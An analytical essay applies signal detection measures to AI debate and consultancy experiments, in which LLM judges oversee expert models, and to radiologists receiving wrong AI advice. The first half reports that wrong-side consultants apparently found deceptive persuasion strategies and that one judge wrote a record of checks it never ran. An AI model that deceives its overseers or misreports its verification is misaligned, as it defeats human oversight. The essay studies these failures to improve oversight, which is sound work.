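When the researchers extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, right and wrong consultants both became less convincing, yet the judge's accuracy rose. With d' unchanged, the neutral judge would lose accuracy if it accepted answers less often, but the deferential judge would gain it. If the deferential judge's c fell from 1.84 to 1.5, it would accept 84% of wrong answers instead of 91%, but still accept 98% of right ones, and its accuracy would rise to 57% (own calculation). The researchers offer a similar explanation, that the judge becomes less sycophantic as it asks more questions. They did not find the same benefit in debate, where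 GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell markedly after two rounds.

The judge's confidence fits the other explanation better. If the deferential judge's confidence followed its suspicion, then among the fifth of verdicts it was most confident in, 82% would be correct (own calculation). But the paper reports that the judge's accuracy was not high even on its most confident consultancy verdicts. Overconfidence may explain this, since a judge that is almost certain of everything gives nearly the same rating to every answer.

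Taking the majority of several verdicts raised accuracy by 4 points in debate and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting can correct only errors that vary between runs, so the judge seems to have repeated the same errors in consultancy, which is consistent with either explanation.

### What persuasion did to the two curves

The researchers also varied N, the number of drafts from which a second model picked the most persuasive argument. As N rose, consultants won more often and judges became less accurate. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one. The researchers suggest that selecting among drafts gave consultants a chance to find deceptive strategies.

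The larger gain for wrong consultants doesn't by itself show that the judge's discrimination fell, because right consultants already win most of the time and have less room to improve. Suppose both become more persuasive by half a standard deviation, so that d' stays at 1 while c rises from 0.5 to 1. Wrong consultants then go from winning 50% of the time to 69%, right ones go from 84% to 93%, and accuracy falls from 67% to 62% (own calculation).

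A similar problem affects the paper's plot of accuracy against the consultants' win rate. The researchers added a point to the fitted line at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate. Any judge that always accepts the consultant's answer will land on that point, however perceptive it is, because it will be right half the time. The downward slope is therefore not evidence of worse discrimination.

We would separate the two effects by converting the win rates at each N to z values. If the lines for right and wrong consultants rise in parallel, persuasion raised only c. If they converge, d' also fell. In either case, the arguments caused the shift, because the judge was a fixed model that processed each transcript separately, so earlier consultants could not have made it more likely to accept later ones.

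In debate, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Since persuasion that helps both sides equally cancels out in a forced choice, the improvement means selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but the effect was small and, on closed tasks, hard to see.

### Adding a critic: five pairs of models

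We can calculate d' and c for Elasky and colleagues' study from published rates. In both protocols, a proposer first answers a problem. In consultancy, it then defends its answer to the judge. In debate, a critic based on the same model agrees or disagrees with the answer, and the two then exchange arguments. Neither has to argue for a side it disagrees with.

The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. A programming answer was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer was correct if it exactly matched the correct grid.

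The published error rates are shares of all verdicts, so the rate of wrong acceptances has to be divided by the share of answers that were wrong, and the rate of wrong rejections by the share that were right. In consultancy, for example, Qwen3.5-35B wrongly accepted an answer in 16.0% of all verdicts. Since 26.3% of the answers were wrong, it accepted about 61% of the wrong answers and rejected about 39%, which gives an H of 0.39.

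| Experts and judge | Protocol | H | F | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Consultancy | 102/260 | 35/728 | 1.39 (1.17 to 1.60) | 0.96 (0.86 to 1.07) |
| | Debate | 172/257 | 33/719 | 2.12 (1.89 to 2.34) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | Consultancy | 23/45 | 1/75 | 2.09 (1.33 to 2.84) | 1.02 (0.64 to 1.39) |
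| | Debate | 35/45 | 0/75 | 3.22 (2.15 to 4.30) | 0.87 (0.33 to 1.40) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | Consultancy | 14/47 | 3/72 | 1.15 (0.53 to 1.77) | 1.09 (0.78 to 1.40) |
| | Debate | 25/47 | 1/72 | 2.12 (1.37 to 2.87) | 0.98 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | Consultancy | 185/319 | 45/670 | 1.69 (1.49 to 1.89) | 0.65 (0.55 to 0.75) |
| | Debate | 184/317 | 33/665 | 1.84 (1.63 to 2.06) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.83) |
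| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | Consultancy | 245/396 | 117/742 | 1.30 (1.14 to 1.47) | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| | Debate | 197/344 | 74/644 | 1.38 (1.20 to 1.56) | 0.51 (0.42 to 0.60) |

(Own calculation, with the log-linear correction throughout. The counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages and assume that the expert model was right equally often in both protocols. This is only approximate for Gemini, whose consultancies did not always concern the same answers as its debates.)

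In the first three pairs, the critic cut wrongful acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, or 23 to 28 points as a share of the wrong answers, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. A lower threshold for rejection could not have produced this result alone. If Qwen3.5-35B had reached the same hit rate only by lowering its threshold, it would have rejected 17% of right answers instead of 5% (own calculation).

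The critic therefore improved discrimination. For Qwen3.5-35B, d' rose by 0.73 (0.42 to 1.04). The two logic pairs have too few wrongful rejections to give precise estimates separately, but together they show a rise of 1.03 (0.25 to 1.82). (Own calculation. These intervals treat the two protocols as independent, although they mostly used the same answers.)

The criterion c of Qwen3.5-35B also fell, by 0.34, but this doesn't mean the judge became stricter in general. If only the wrong answers came to look more suspicious to the judge, the 0.73 rise in d' would move the midpoint between the right-answer and wrong-answer distributions by 0.37 and lower c by the same amount, which is enough to explain the whole fall.

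In the last two pairs, d' rose by 0.15 (−0.14 to 0.44) and 0.08 (−0.17 to 0.32). These intervals exclude a gain as large as Qwen3.5-35B's but are compatible with a modest gain. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, was more accepting in debate than in consultancy, with c higher by 0.16 (0.03 to 0.28, own calculation), although its consultancies covered a somewhat larger set of problems than its debates.

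### What a one-sided defence adds

Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge each answer without a defence. Comparing the two conditions shows that most of the deference on the logic puzzles came from the consultant's advocacy. The defence raised c from 0.28 to 1.02 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.07 to 1.09 for Opus 4.5 (own calculation). It changed 39 of the 119 Opus verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only three the other way.

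The defence still reduced total errors, because both judges had been rejecting many correct solutions that they could not work out themselves. Opus 4.5, for instance, had rejected 25 of 72 correct answers, but rejected only 3 after the proposer explained them. An explanation can make a judge better informed as well as more deferential, since d' rose by 0.64 across the two logic pairs, although the interval only just excludes zero (0.05 to 1.23, own calculation).

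On code, the consultant's defence barely changed the criterion c for Qwen3.5-35B (0.95 without it, 0.96 with it) or gpt-oss-20B (0.68 without it, 0.65 with it). Both judges were already inclined to accept the program without a defence, so removing the consultant would not correct their leniency.

### Must the critic be better than the judge?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must classify answers more accurately than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. They used macro-F1 to compare critic and judge for the first condition, but d' separates the critic-judge pairs just as clearly.

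| Judge | Judge with the answer only: d', c | Critic's own verdicts: d', c | Judge after the critic's opening: d', c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.15, 0.95 | 2.27, 0.53 | 2.20, 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.29, 0.28 | 2.80, 0.66 | 3.15, 0.90 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.62, 0.07 | 1.80, 0.92 | 2.07, 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.84, 0.68 | 1.62, 0.89 | 1.77, 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.25, 0.18 | 1.30, 0.32 | 1.40, 0.23 |

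(Own calculation, with the log-linear correction. The 95% margins for d' are about ±0.2 for the three code judges and between ±0.5 and ±1.1 for the two logic judges. Those for c are half as wide.)

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic's d' exceeded the judge's by more than 1. In the other two, the critic's d' was slightly lower than the judge's or about the same. A follow-up test supports the explanation. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge of the same transcripts, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 in debate. The critic helped the larger judge less, and debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3.

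A critic shouldn't have to be better than the judge to help, though, because two equally good overseers who make different mistakes can do better together than either alone. If the judge's and critic's assessments were independent, combining them perfectly would give a d' of 2.45 for gpt-oss-20B and 1.80 for Qwen3-4B (own calculation). Neither judge came near these values. The judges may have failed to use the critic's input, or the critic may have found the same answers suspicious as they did, which is plausible when judge and critic come from the same model family.

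### Checking the critic or following it

In every pair, the judge's d' after the critic's opening was close to the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic's verdict without reading the answer would produce the same result. Debate may therefore have shifted the judge's deference from the proposer to the critic, in which case the judge would appear more discriminating only because it was copying a better source.

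Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts for signs that the judges had done independent work, such as tracing the program or testing the proposed rule. The three judges that benefited showed such work in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts in debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 82% in consultancy, 31% in full debate and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, the shares were 67%, 53% and 25%, in the same order.

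Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In one, the program was wrong because it accepted impossible inputs. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, retraced the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and judged the program correct. After the critic pointed out the correct lower limit, the judge rederived it, tested an input that neither expert had used and rejected the program.

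In the other problem, the critic correctly pointed out that a gpt-oss program failed on an input of zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of tests in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. A judge's written record of its checks is therefore weak evidence that it checked anything.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar weakness when they read 12 of the mistakes Gemini Pro 1.5 made as a judge on a logic task. Eleven came from the judge's own reasoning errors, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

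The reviews support the second condition, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the first. Both conditions fail in the same two pairs, and a judge cannot gain by copying a critic that is no better than itself. To test the second condition alone, we would need a pair with a much better critic and a judge that does not check. If that judge improved as much as the others, checking would be unnecessary for accuracy, although it would still protect the judge from a dishonest critic. The reviews also came from a single model, and no person has checked its labels yet.

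A direct test for copying would give the judge some obviously false criticisms. A judge that follows the critic would start rejecting right answers, while one that checks the criticisms would not. The critics in this experiment rarely made such criticisms. They objected wrongly to about 1% to 2% of all answers on the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% on code, where they had usually traced the program incorrectly.

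Later speeches affected only the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. When it read the rebuttals as well as the critic's opening, it changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. Its criterion c rose by 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40), while its d' stayed at about 1.4 (own calculation). Macro-F1 barely changed, so the usual score would not have shown this increase in deference.

### When the answer key is wrong

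All these values depend on correct labels, and faulty labels made the results of an earlier experiment badly misleading. When Elasky and Nakasako ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of the wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Taken at face value, these rates would suggest that debate had made the judges far more deferential.

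They traced the problem to the tasks. A later automated review found at least one flaw in 57% of them, most often an ambiguous specification. In one task, the description said that both the start date and the end date counted, so the period from 1 to 10 January should have ten days, but the test required nine. Both experts and the judge followed the description, and the scoring counted the judge's correct acceptance as a miss. The researchers used CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 for the main comparison because those have more reliable answer keys.

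### Experts that settle their own disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shift most of the work from the judge to the experts. They tested judges on difficult questions from the benchmarks GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and concentrated on cases where two experts began with different answers, one of them right. In standard debate, where both experts had to keep their positions, judges were right 49.2% of the time. For a choice between two answers, that is roughly chance and means a d' of about zero (own calculation).

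In the new protocol, the experts look for the point their disagreement depends on and may change their minds. If they agree, the judge sees their shared conclusion. If they still disagree, the judge chooses between them. Accuracy rose to 62.1%.

This gain doesn't require a better judge. A judge that accepted every shared conclusion and guessed whenever the experts still disagreed would not be distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It would still score 62.1% if the experts converged on the right answer 24 percentage points more often than on the wrong one (own calculation). The theory behind the protocol similarly assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, and concludes that accuracy depends mainly on the experts when they usually reach agreement.

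A judge that cannot follow the argument may do best to defer to the experts, as long as they are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that experts generally are, and acknowledge that a dishonest one would threaten both protocols. To find out whether the judge adds any protection, researchers would have to show it agreed answers, some right and some wrong, and report how often it rejects each kind.

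## Radiologists given right and wrong AI advice

In a reader study, radiologists ("readers") interpret a fixed set of images, and the experimenters know which patients are ill, usually from biopsies or later scans. In some of these studies, the readers also see an AI system's verdict on each image, which may be wrong. These AI-assisted studies are the closest medical match to overseeing AI models, because an expert sees an output, can check it against the evidence, and then accepts or overrules it. The main difference is that the radiologist may be better than the AI at the task. The AI also gives only a mark, a category or a probability, so the radiologist has no argument to evaluate.

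### Disease or AI error as the signal

Medical papers usually treat disease as the signal. They report the detection rate (the share of diseased cases that readers find) and the false-positive rate (the share of healthy cases that readers call diseased). To study deference, we need to treat AI error as the signal. A researcher can convert the results by sorting every verdict into eight cells, based on whether the patient is diseased, whether the AI flagged or cleared the case, and what the reader decided.

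In this invented example, an AI flags 80% of 200 diseased cases and 20% of 200 healthy ones.

| Patient | AI's output | Reader says diseased | Reader says healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Flagged (right) | 152 | 8 |
| Healthy | Flagged (wrong) | 22 | 18 |
| Diseased | Cleared (wrong) | 27 | 13 |
| Healthy | Cleared (right) | 24 | 136 |

With disease as the signal, the reader detects 179 of the 200 diseased cases and makes 46 false-positive calls. With AI error as the signal, the reader rejects 45 of the AI's 80 errors (18 wrong flags and 27 wrong clearances) and 32 of its 320 correct outputs.

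Published papers often omit some of the cells. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore, counts only the cases where radiologists and AI disagreed. Consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI (95% interval 40 to 51%), and junior residents in 33% of theirs (30 to 36%, own calculation). We can't calculate H or F without the cases where both agreed.

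### Two thresholds for one reader

A patient flagged by the AI is more likely to have the disease, so a reader should need less evidence from the image to call that patient diseased, and more if the AI has cleared the patient. Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent-criterion model therefore gives the reader one threshold for flagged cases and another for cleared ones. To apply it, we compute d' and c separately for the two groups.

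| Cases | Signal | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Disease | 179/200 | 46/200 | 1.99 | −0.26 |
| All | AI error | 45/80 | 32/320 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| Flagged | AI error | 18/40 | 8/160 | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| Cleared | AI error | 27/40 | 24/160 | 1.49 | 0.29 |

(Own calculation from the invented counts. In the first row, a negative c means leaning towards "diseased".)

The d' of 1.99 in the first row measures the reader and the AI together. The reader's own d' is about 1.5, as the last two rows show. Treating disease rather than AI error as the signal leaves d' unchanged within both the cleared and the flagged cases. It also leaves c unchanged for cleared cases but reverses its sign for flagged ones, because overruling a flag means saying "healthy". The distance between the reader's two thresholds is therefore the sum of the c values in the last two rows, here 1.18, and it measures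 how far the AI's output moves the reader. The separate values show that the reader is much more reluctant to overrule a flag than a clearance.

Some papers give the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. These four rates are enough. If we compute d' in the medical way, with disease as the signal, for each set of cases, then

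reader's d' = ½ [d'(AI right) + d'(AI wrong)]

gap = ½ [d'(AI right) − d'(AI wrong)]

In the example, the two values are 2.68 and 0.33, which again give a reader's d' of 1.5 and a gap of 1.18.

A gap is not a mistake in itself. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, explain how large it should be. The reader replaces the general probability of disease with its probability given the AI's output, a rule that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also uses. If the AI flags a share D of diseased cases and a share P of healthy ones, then in units of c

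ideal gap = ln[D(1 − P) / (P(1 − D))] / d'

For the AI in the example and a reader with a d' of 1.5, the ideal gap is 1.85. The reader with a gap of 1.18 defers too little, but the ideal gap would raise the combined d' only from 1.99 to about 2.06 (own calculation). Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a reader and an aid who each have a d' of 1 can reach at most about 1.3 together, and that the same reader would reach only 1.08 with an aid whose d' is 0.5.

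People rarely set the ideal gap. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer had students monitor a simulated production process using a warning light. They partly adjusted their responses to how informative the light was, but kept responding to it even when it was unrelated to the state of the process. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. Meyer's 2001 article suggests that trust in a warning has two parts, now commonly called compliance (acting when the warning appears) and reliance (not acting when it is absent). In the contingent-criterion model, c for flagged cases measures compliance and c for cleared cases measures reliance.

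The model assumes that the AI and the reader make their errors independently. In practice, a harmless shadow may look like a tumour to both. Suppose a neutral reader with a d' of 1.5 never sees the AI's output, but the reader's impressions and the AI's have a correlation of 0.5 among patients with the same true condition. Sorting this reader's verdicts by the AI's output would still produce a gap of 0.92 and lower d' within each group to 1.04 (own calculation), so the reader would appear to defer to the AI. Researchers can remove this effect by having the same readers also read the same cases without AI, then subtracting the unaided gap from the aided one.

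### Cancers without a prompt

The best-known early study concerns computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 British film readers decide which of 60 women to recall for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and CAD had failed to mark 20 of these cancers correctly, according to the methods section (half, according to the abstract). The readers had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and the researchers tried to hide from them how much worse it performed this time.

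Readers using CAD recalled only 52% of the cancers on average. To test whether the cases were just hard, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled significantly more of the cancers. The difference was largest for the cancers that CAD had missed. The two groups were not randomly assigned, but the CAD group included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain its lower score.

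In a later article, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) quote detection rates of 21% with CAD and 46% without it for cancers that CAD missed. The 21% cannot apply to all 20 missed cancers. If it did, readers would have averaged at most 47% (own calculation), even if they had recalled every correctly marked cancer, but the reported average is 52%. The 21% more likely refers to the cancers that had no marks at all.

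A fall from 46% to 21% is a drop of 0.71 in z(H). If the readers had only raised their threshold for unmarked cases, their false alarm rate on healthy unmarked cases would have fallen by the same amount in z units, for example from 10% to 2.3%. If they had instead looked less carefully, that rate could have stayed the same. We cannot calculate d' or c from the detection rates alone, and the experiment was poorly suited to measuring false alarms on unmarked cases because CAD left only 27% of the healthy cases unmarked, about eight films (own calculation).

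A more recent study in *Radiology* tracked where readers looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was normal. They also made fewer and shorter fixations on these cases. A reader who only required more evidence before reporting cancer would not need to look less, so at least part of the deference seems to have come from checking less, which can lower discrimination. If the whole drop had come from copying the AI, and 71% is the detection rate for the same cancers without AI, readers would have copied it on 45% of them (own calculation).

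### Planted errors on chest X-rays

Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and say whether each patient needed a CT scan. Each radiologist read the set four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI systems. The researchers had in fact written the AI outputs themselves, clearing four patients with cancer and flagging eight healthy ones. In one condition the radiologists believed that the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, in another that it would delete the result, and in the third the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth had seen through the cover story.

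The published rates for the 12 planted errors are as follows.

| Condition | Wrong clearances rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Rise in c, cleared cases | Rise in c, flagged cases | Rise in gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 97.3% | 48.6% | | | |
| AI result kept | 67.0% | 14.0% | 1.49 | 1.05 | 2.5 (1.1 to 3.9) |
| AI result deleted | 73.3% | 19.5% | 1.30 | 0.82 | 2.1 (0.7 to 3.5) |
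| AI result kept, with box | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.11 | 0.82 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.5) |

(Own calculation of the last three columns, assuming that d' stayed the same. The "No AI" row shows how often readers made the opposite call to the AI's unseen output. The intervals combine the published ones as if the conditions were independent. They are probably too wide for these films, since the same people read them each time, but 12 films say little about others.)

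The article reports the results for correct AI output in a supplement, so its main figures give H but not F. The last three columns therefore show how much the radiologists' deference would have had to change if their discrimination had stayed the same.

Even a gap of 2.5 would not prove that the radiologists trusted the AI too much, because a reader who makes good use of an accurate AI will sometimes make an error by following it that they would have avoided alone. The AI flagged 41 of the 45 cancers and 8 of the 45 healthy cases. On the 12 planted errors, the radiologists had a d' of 1.89 without AI, with disease as the signal. For a reader with that d', the ideal gap would be 2.0 (own calculation), which is well inside all three intervals.

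Without AI, the radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers, so these cancers can serve as obvious planted errors. If the only change with AI had been that radiologists sometimes copied it without looking, they would have copied 31% of the wrong clearances but 71% of the wrong flags when the result was kept (own calculation). Such different rates are possible, but a shifted threshold is a simpler explanation. It would hardly change how often radiologists reject a glaring error but would greatly reduce how often they reject a borderline one, and the wrongly flagged healthy cases were borderline even without AI.

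This experiment also shows why researchers should not calculate the medical d' from AI errors alone. In this subset, the AI had cleared every diseased patient and flagged every healthy one, so any deference to it lowers the measured d'. The value drops from 1.89 without AI to −0.64 with the result kept (own calculation). The same drop would occur if the radiologists' discrimination stayed at 1.89 and their thresholds for flagged and cleared patients moved 2.5 apart, so it does not show that they had started to mistake healthy lungs for diseased ones.

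### Experience

Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of experience in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

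| Readers | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Lowest possible d' | Highest possible c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

(Own calculation of the last two columns. The review does not give the size of each group, so there are no intervals.)

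We cannot calculate d' and c exactly here because BI-RADS has more than two categories. When the AI's suggestion is right, every incorrect rating is a rejection of it, so the share of incorrect ratings equals F. When the suggestion is wrong, a radiologist could reject it and still choose another wrong category, so the share of correct ratings is only a minimum for H.

The false-alarm rate was close to 20% in all three groups, while the minimum hit rate more than doubled with experience. If experience had only lowered the threshold for overruling the AI, both rates would have risen, so it probably improved discrimination. Alternatively, inexperienced readers may often have rejected a wrong suggestion in favour of another wrong category. To match even the lowest possible d' of the very experienced group, they would have had to do this on about 30% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions (own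 calculation).

Experienced readers can also resist wrong advice without trusting the AI any less. The ideal gap shrinks as d' grows, because a reader who gets more from the image should need less help. With the AI from the worked example, an ideal reader, who gives the AI exactly the weight it deserves, would reject 19% of its errors with a d' of 1, 62% with a d' of 2 and 85% with a d' of 3. Ideal readers at all three skill levels would reject between 2% and 5% of the right outputs (own calculation). This pattern fits a conference finding, reported by Barnes (2008) for the trade site AuntMinnie, that readers who were better at telling cancers from non-cancers without CAD were less swayed by incorrect marks.

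A smaller study shows the criterion more directly because it reports rates with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI system and once without. The AI had marked something on every scan, and on half of them at least one mark was wrong. The signal is therefore a false mark, and a radiologist rejects it by reporting no aneurysm.

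| Readers | AI shown | H | F | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | No | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.32 (0.63 to 2.01) | −0.18 (−0.53 to 0.17) |
| | Yes | 0.66 | 0.00 | 2.54 (1.33 to 3.75) | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.48) |
| Moderately experienced | No | 0.70 | 0.03 | 2.20 (1.29 to 3.11) | 0.59 (0.14 to 1.05) |
| | Yes | 0.79 | 0.03 | 2.47 (1.54 to 3.40) | 0.46 (0.00 to 0.92) |
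| Very experienced | No | 0.88 | 0.03 | 2.81 (1.84 to 3.77) | 0.29 (−0.19 to 0.77) |
| | Yes | 0.94 | 0.06 | 2.89 (1.95 to 3.84) | 0.00 (−0.47 to 0.47) |

(Own calculation from the published rates per patient, with the log-linear correction. It assumes about 30 readings with an aneurysm and 30 without in each row. The study counted any false finding as an error, including one the AI had not marked. Without AI, c shows how far readers leaned towards reporting an aneurysm.)

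Among inexperienced readers, c rose by 1.05 (0.35 to 1.75) with AI. Their d' may also have risen, by 1.22, but the interval includes zero (−0.17 to 2.61). An increase is plausible because a mark could direct a reader to an aneurysm they would have overlooked. Neither measure clearly changed in the other two groups. Readers' ratings of the false marks show the same pattern. Inexperienced readers were certain that the marked spot was not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For very experienced readers, the count was 19 both with and without AI.

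All three groups read faster with AI, by about a quarter on average. The very experienced readers saved as much time as the moderately experienced ones without becoming more accepting of false marks, so faster reading alone does not show that a reader is copying the AI. The AI marked every scan, so the study could not test whether readers would also have relied on it to clear patients. Many readers told the researchers that they expected the software to miss little.

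*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately. Two of these found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Two found that people agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, so H was above F and these people had some discrimination.

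### When the AI gives a probability

In the largest of these experiments, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found no simple benefit from skill. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), they recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. In some conditions, the radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists, since most of the diseases have no definitive test.

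The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Accuracy also improved among radiologists who had been unsure, but fell among those who had been confident that a disease was absent. A later analysis of the same data by Yu and colleagues, cited in a footnote, found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted how much they gained from it.

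The published averages are not enough to calculate d' or c, because the AI gave a probability instead of a verdict to accept or reject. However, the researchers recorded the radiologists' yes-or-no decisions on treatment or follow-up. Choosing a cutoff for the AI's probability would turn those records into an eight-cell table.

Their model of the radiologists' beliefs is a continuous version of the contingent-criterion model. In simplified form, it is

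log-odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the reader's own information)

The weights b and d both equal 1 for an ideal reader. If the AI gave only flags and clearances, and its errors were independent of the reader's, the ratio b/d would equal the actual gap divided by the ideal gap (own derivation). Agarwal and colleagues found that b was smaller than d, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement.

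But the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Even without seeing the AI's output, they gave higher probabilities when the AI's probability was higher, both for patients with the disease and for patients without it. A radiologist who has already noticed a shadow and then learns that the AI suspects something may count the same shadow twice. As a result, people can underweight an AI in general and still follow it too far on particular cases. The unaided gap matters because verdicts sorted by the AI's output would have differed even if nobody had seen it.

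There was little sign of copying to save effort. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI than without it.

### Explanations, warnings and stated error rates

The box in the study by Bernstein and colleagues is a simple explanation, because it shows which area led the AI to flag the film. When boxes were added to the same AI's output, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers it had wrongly cleared, compared with 33.0% without boxes. They also detected more of the cancers it had rightly flagged, and made no more false-positive calls on the healthy patients it had wrongly flagged. Among flagged cases, F fell and H did not, so the improvement looks like better discrimination and not just a change of threshold. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the condition with the box always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same films for the fourth time.

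*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* also tested explanations. It gave radiologists suggested BI-RADS categories and tested the effects of explanations and of attempts to shape their attitudes to AI beforehand. It measured how far each rating was from the true category and from the AI's suggestion. These distances do not give a rejection rate, so the results are harder to interpret in terms of error detection and deference.

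Telling radiologists about a system's error rates should affect their criterion, because it changes how much weight the advice deserves, not what the image shows. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* gave radiologists a CAD system's false-alarm rate and asked how likely cancer was. They took the rate into account when the system had flagged the mammogram but not when it had cleared it. This is partly sensible, because the false-alarm rate matters much less after a clearance. If it rises from 5% to 20% and the system still detects as many cancers, the log-odds of cancer should fall by 1.39 after a flag but rise by only 0.17 after a clearance (own calculation). For cleared cases, radiologists mainly need to know how many cancers the system misses. The radiologists gave probabilities instead of verdicts, so the study does not report d' or c.

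Telling radiologists how accurate the AI was in general did not prevent the errors in the larger experiments. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that each AI's AUC was above 0.85, which was true. Agarwal and colleagues described the AI's record to their radiologists and showed them 50 examples of its output before the experiment began. Neither study had a comparison group without this information, so we cannot tell whether it changed the criterion.

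Wrong advice can influence both the search for a tumour and the decision about what the reader has found. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when an incorrect CAD cue was present, so they had seen the mass and misjudged it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* had people examine a simulated mammogram before they saw the CAD cues, to protect their search. They missed fewer cancers than people who saw the cues from the start, with little or no rise in false alarms, which suggests better discrimination. But they gained less from correct cues, missing 11% of correctly marked cancers compared with 6% for people who saw the cues from the start.

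Readers sometimes interpret an image correctly and defer to the AI only when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents rated breast images and recommended how to manage each case, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases that they had categorised correctly despite the wrong estimate, they changed the recommended management to follow the AI. The opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. In the first group of cases, the residents had evidently recognised what was in the image, but a study that recorded only their recommendations could have mistaken their deference for a failure to read it.

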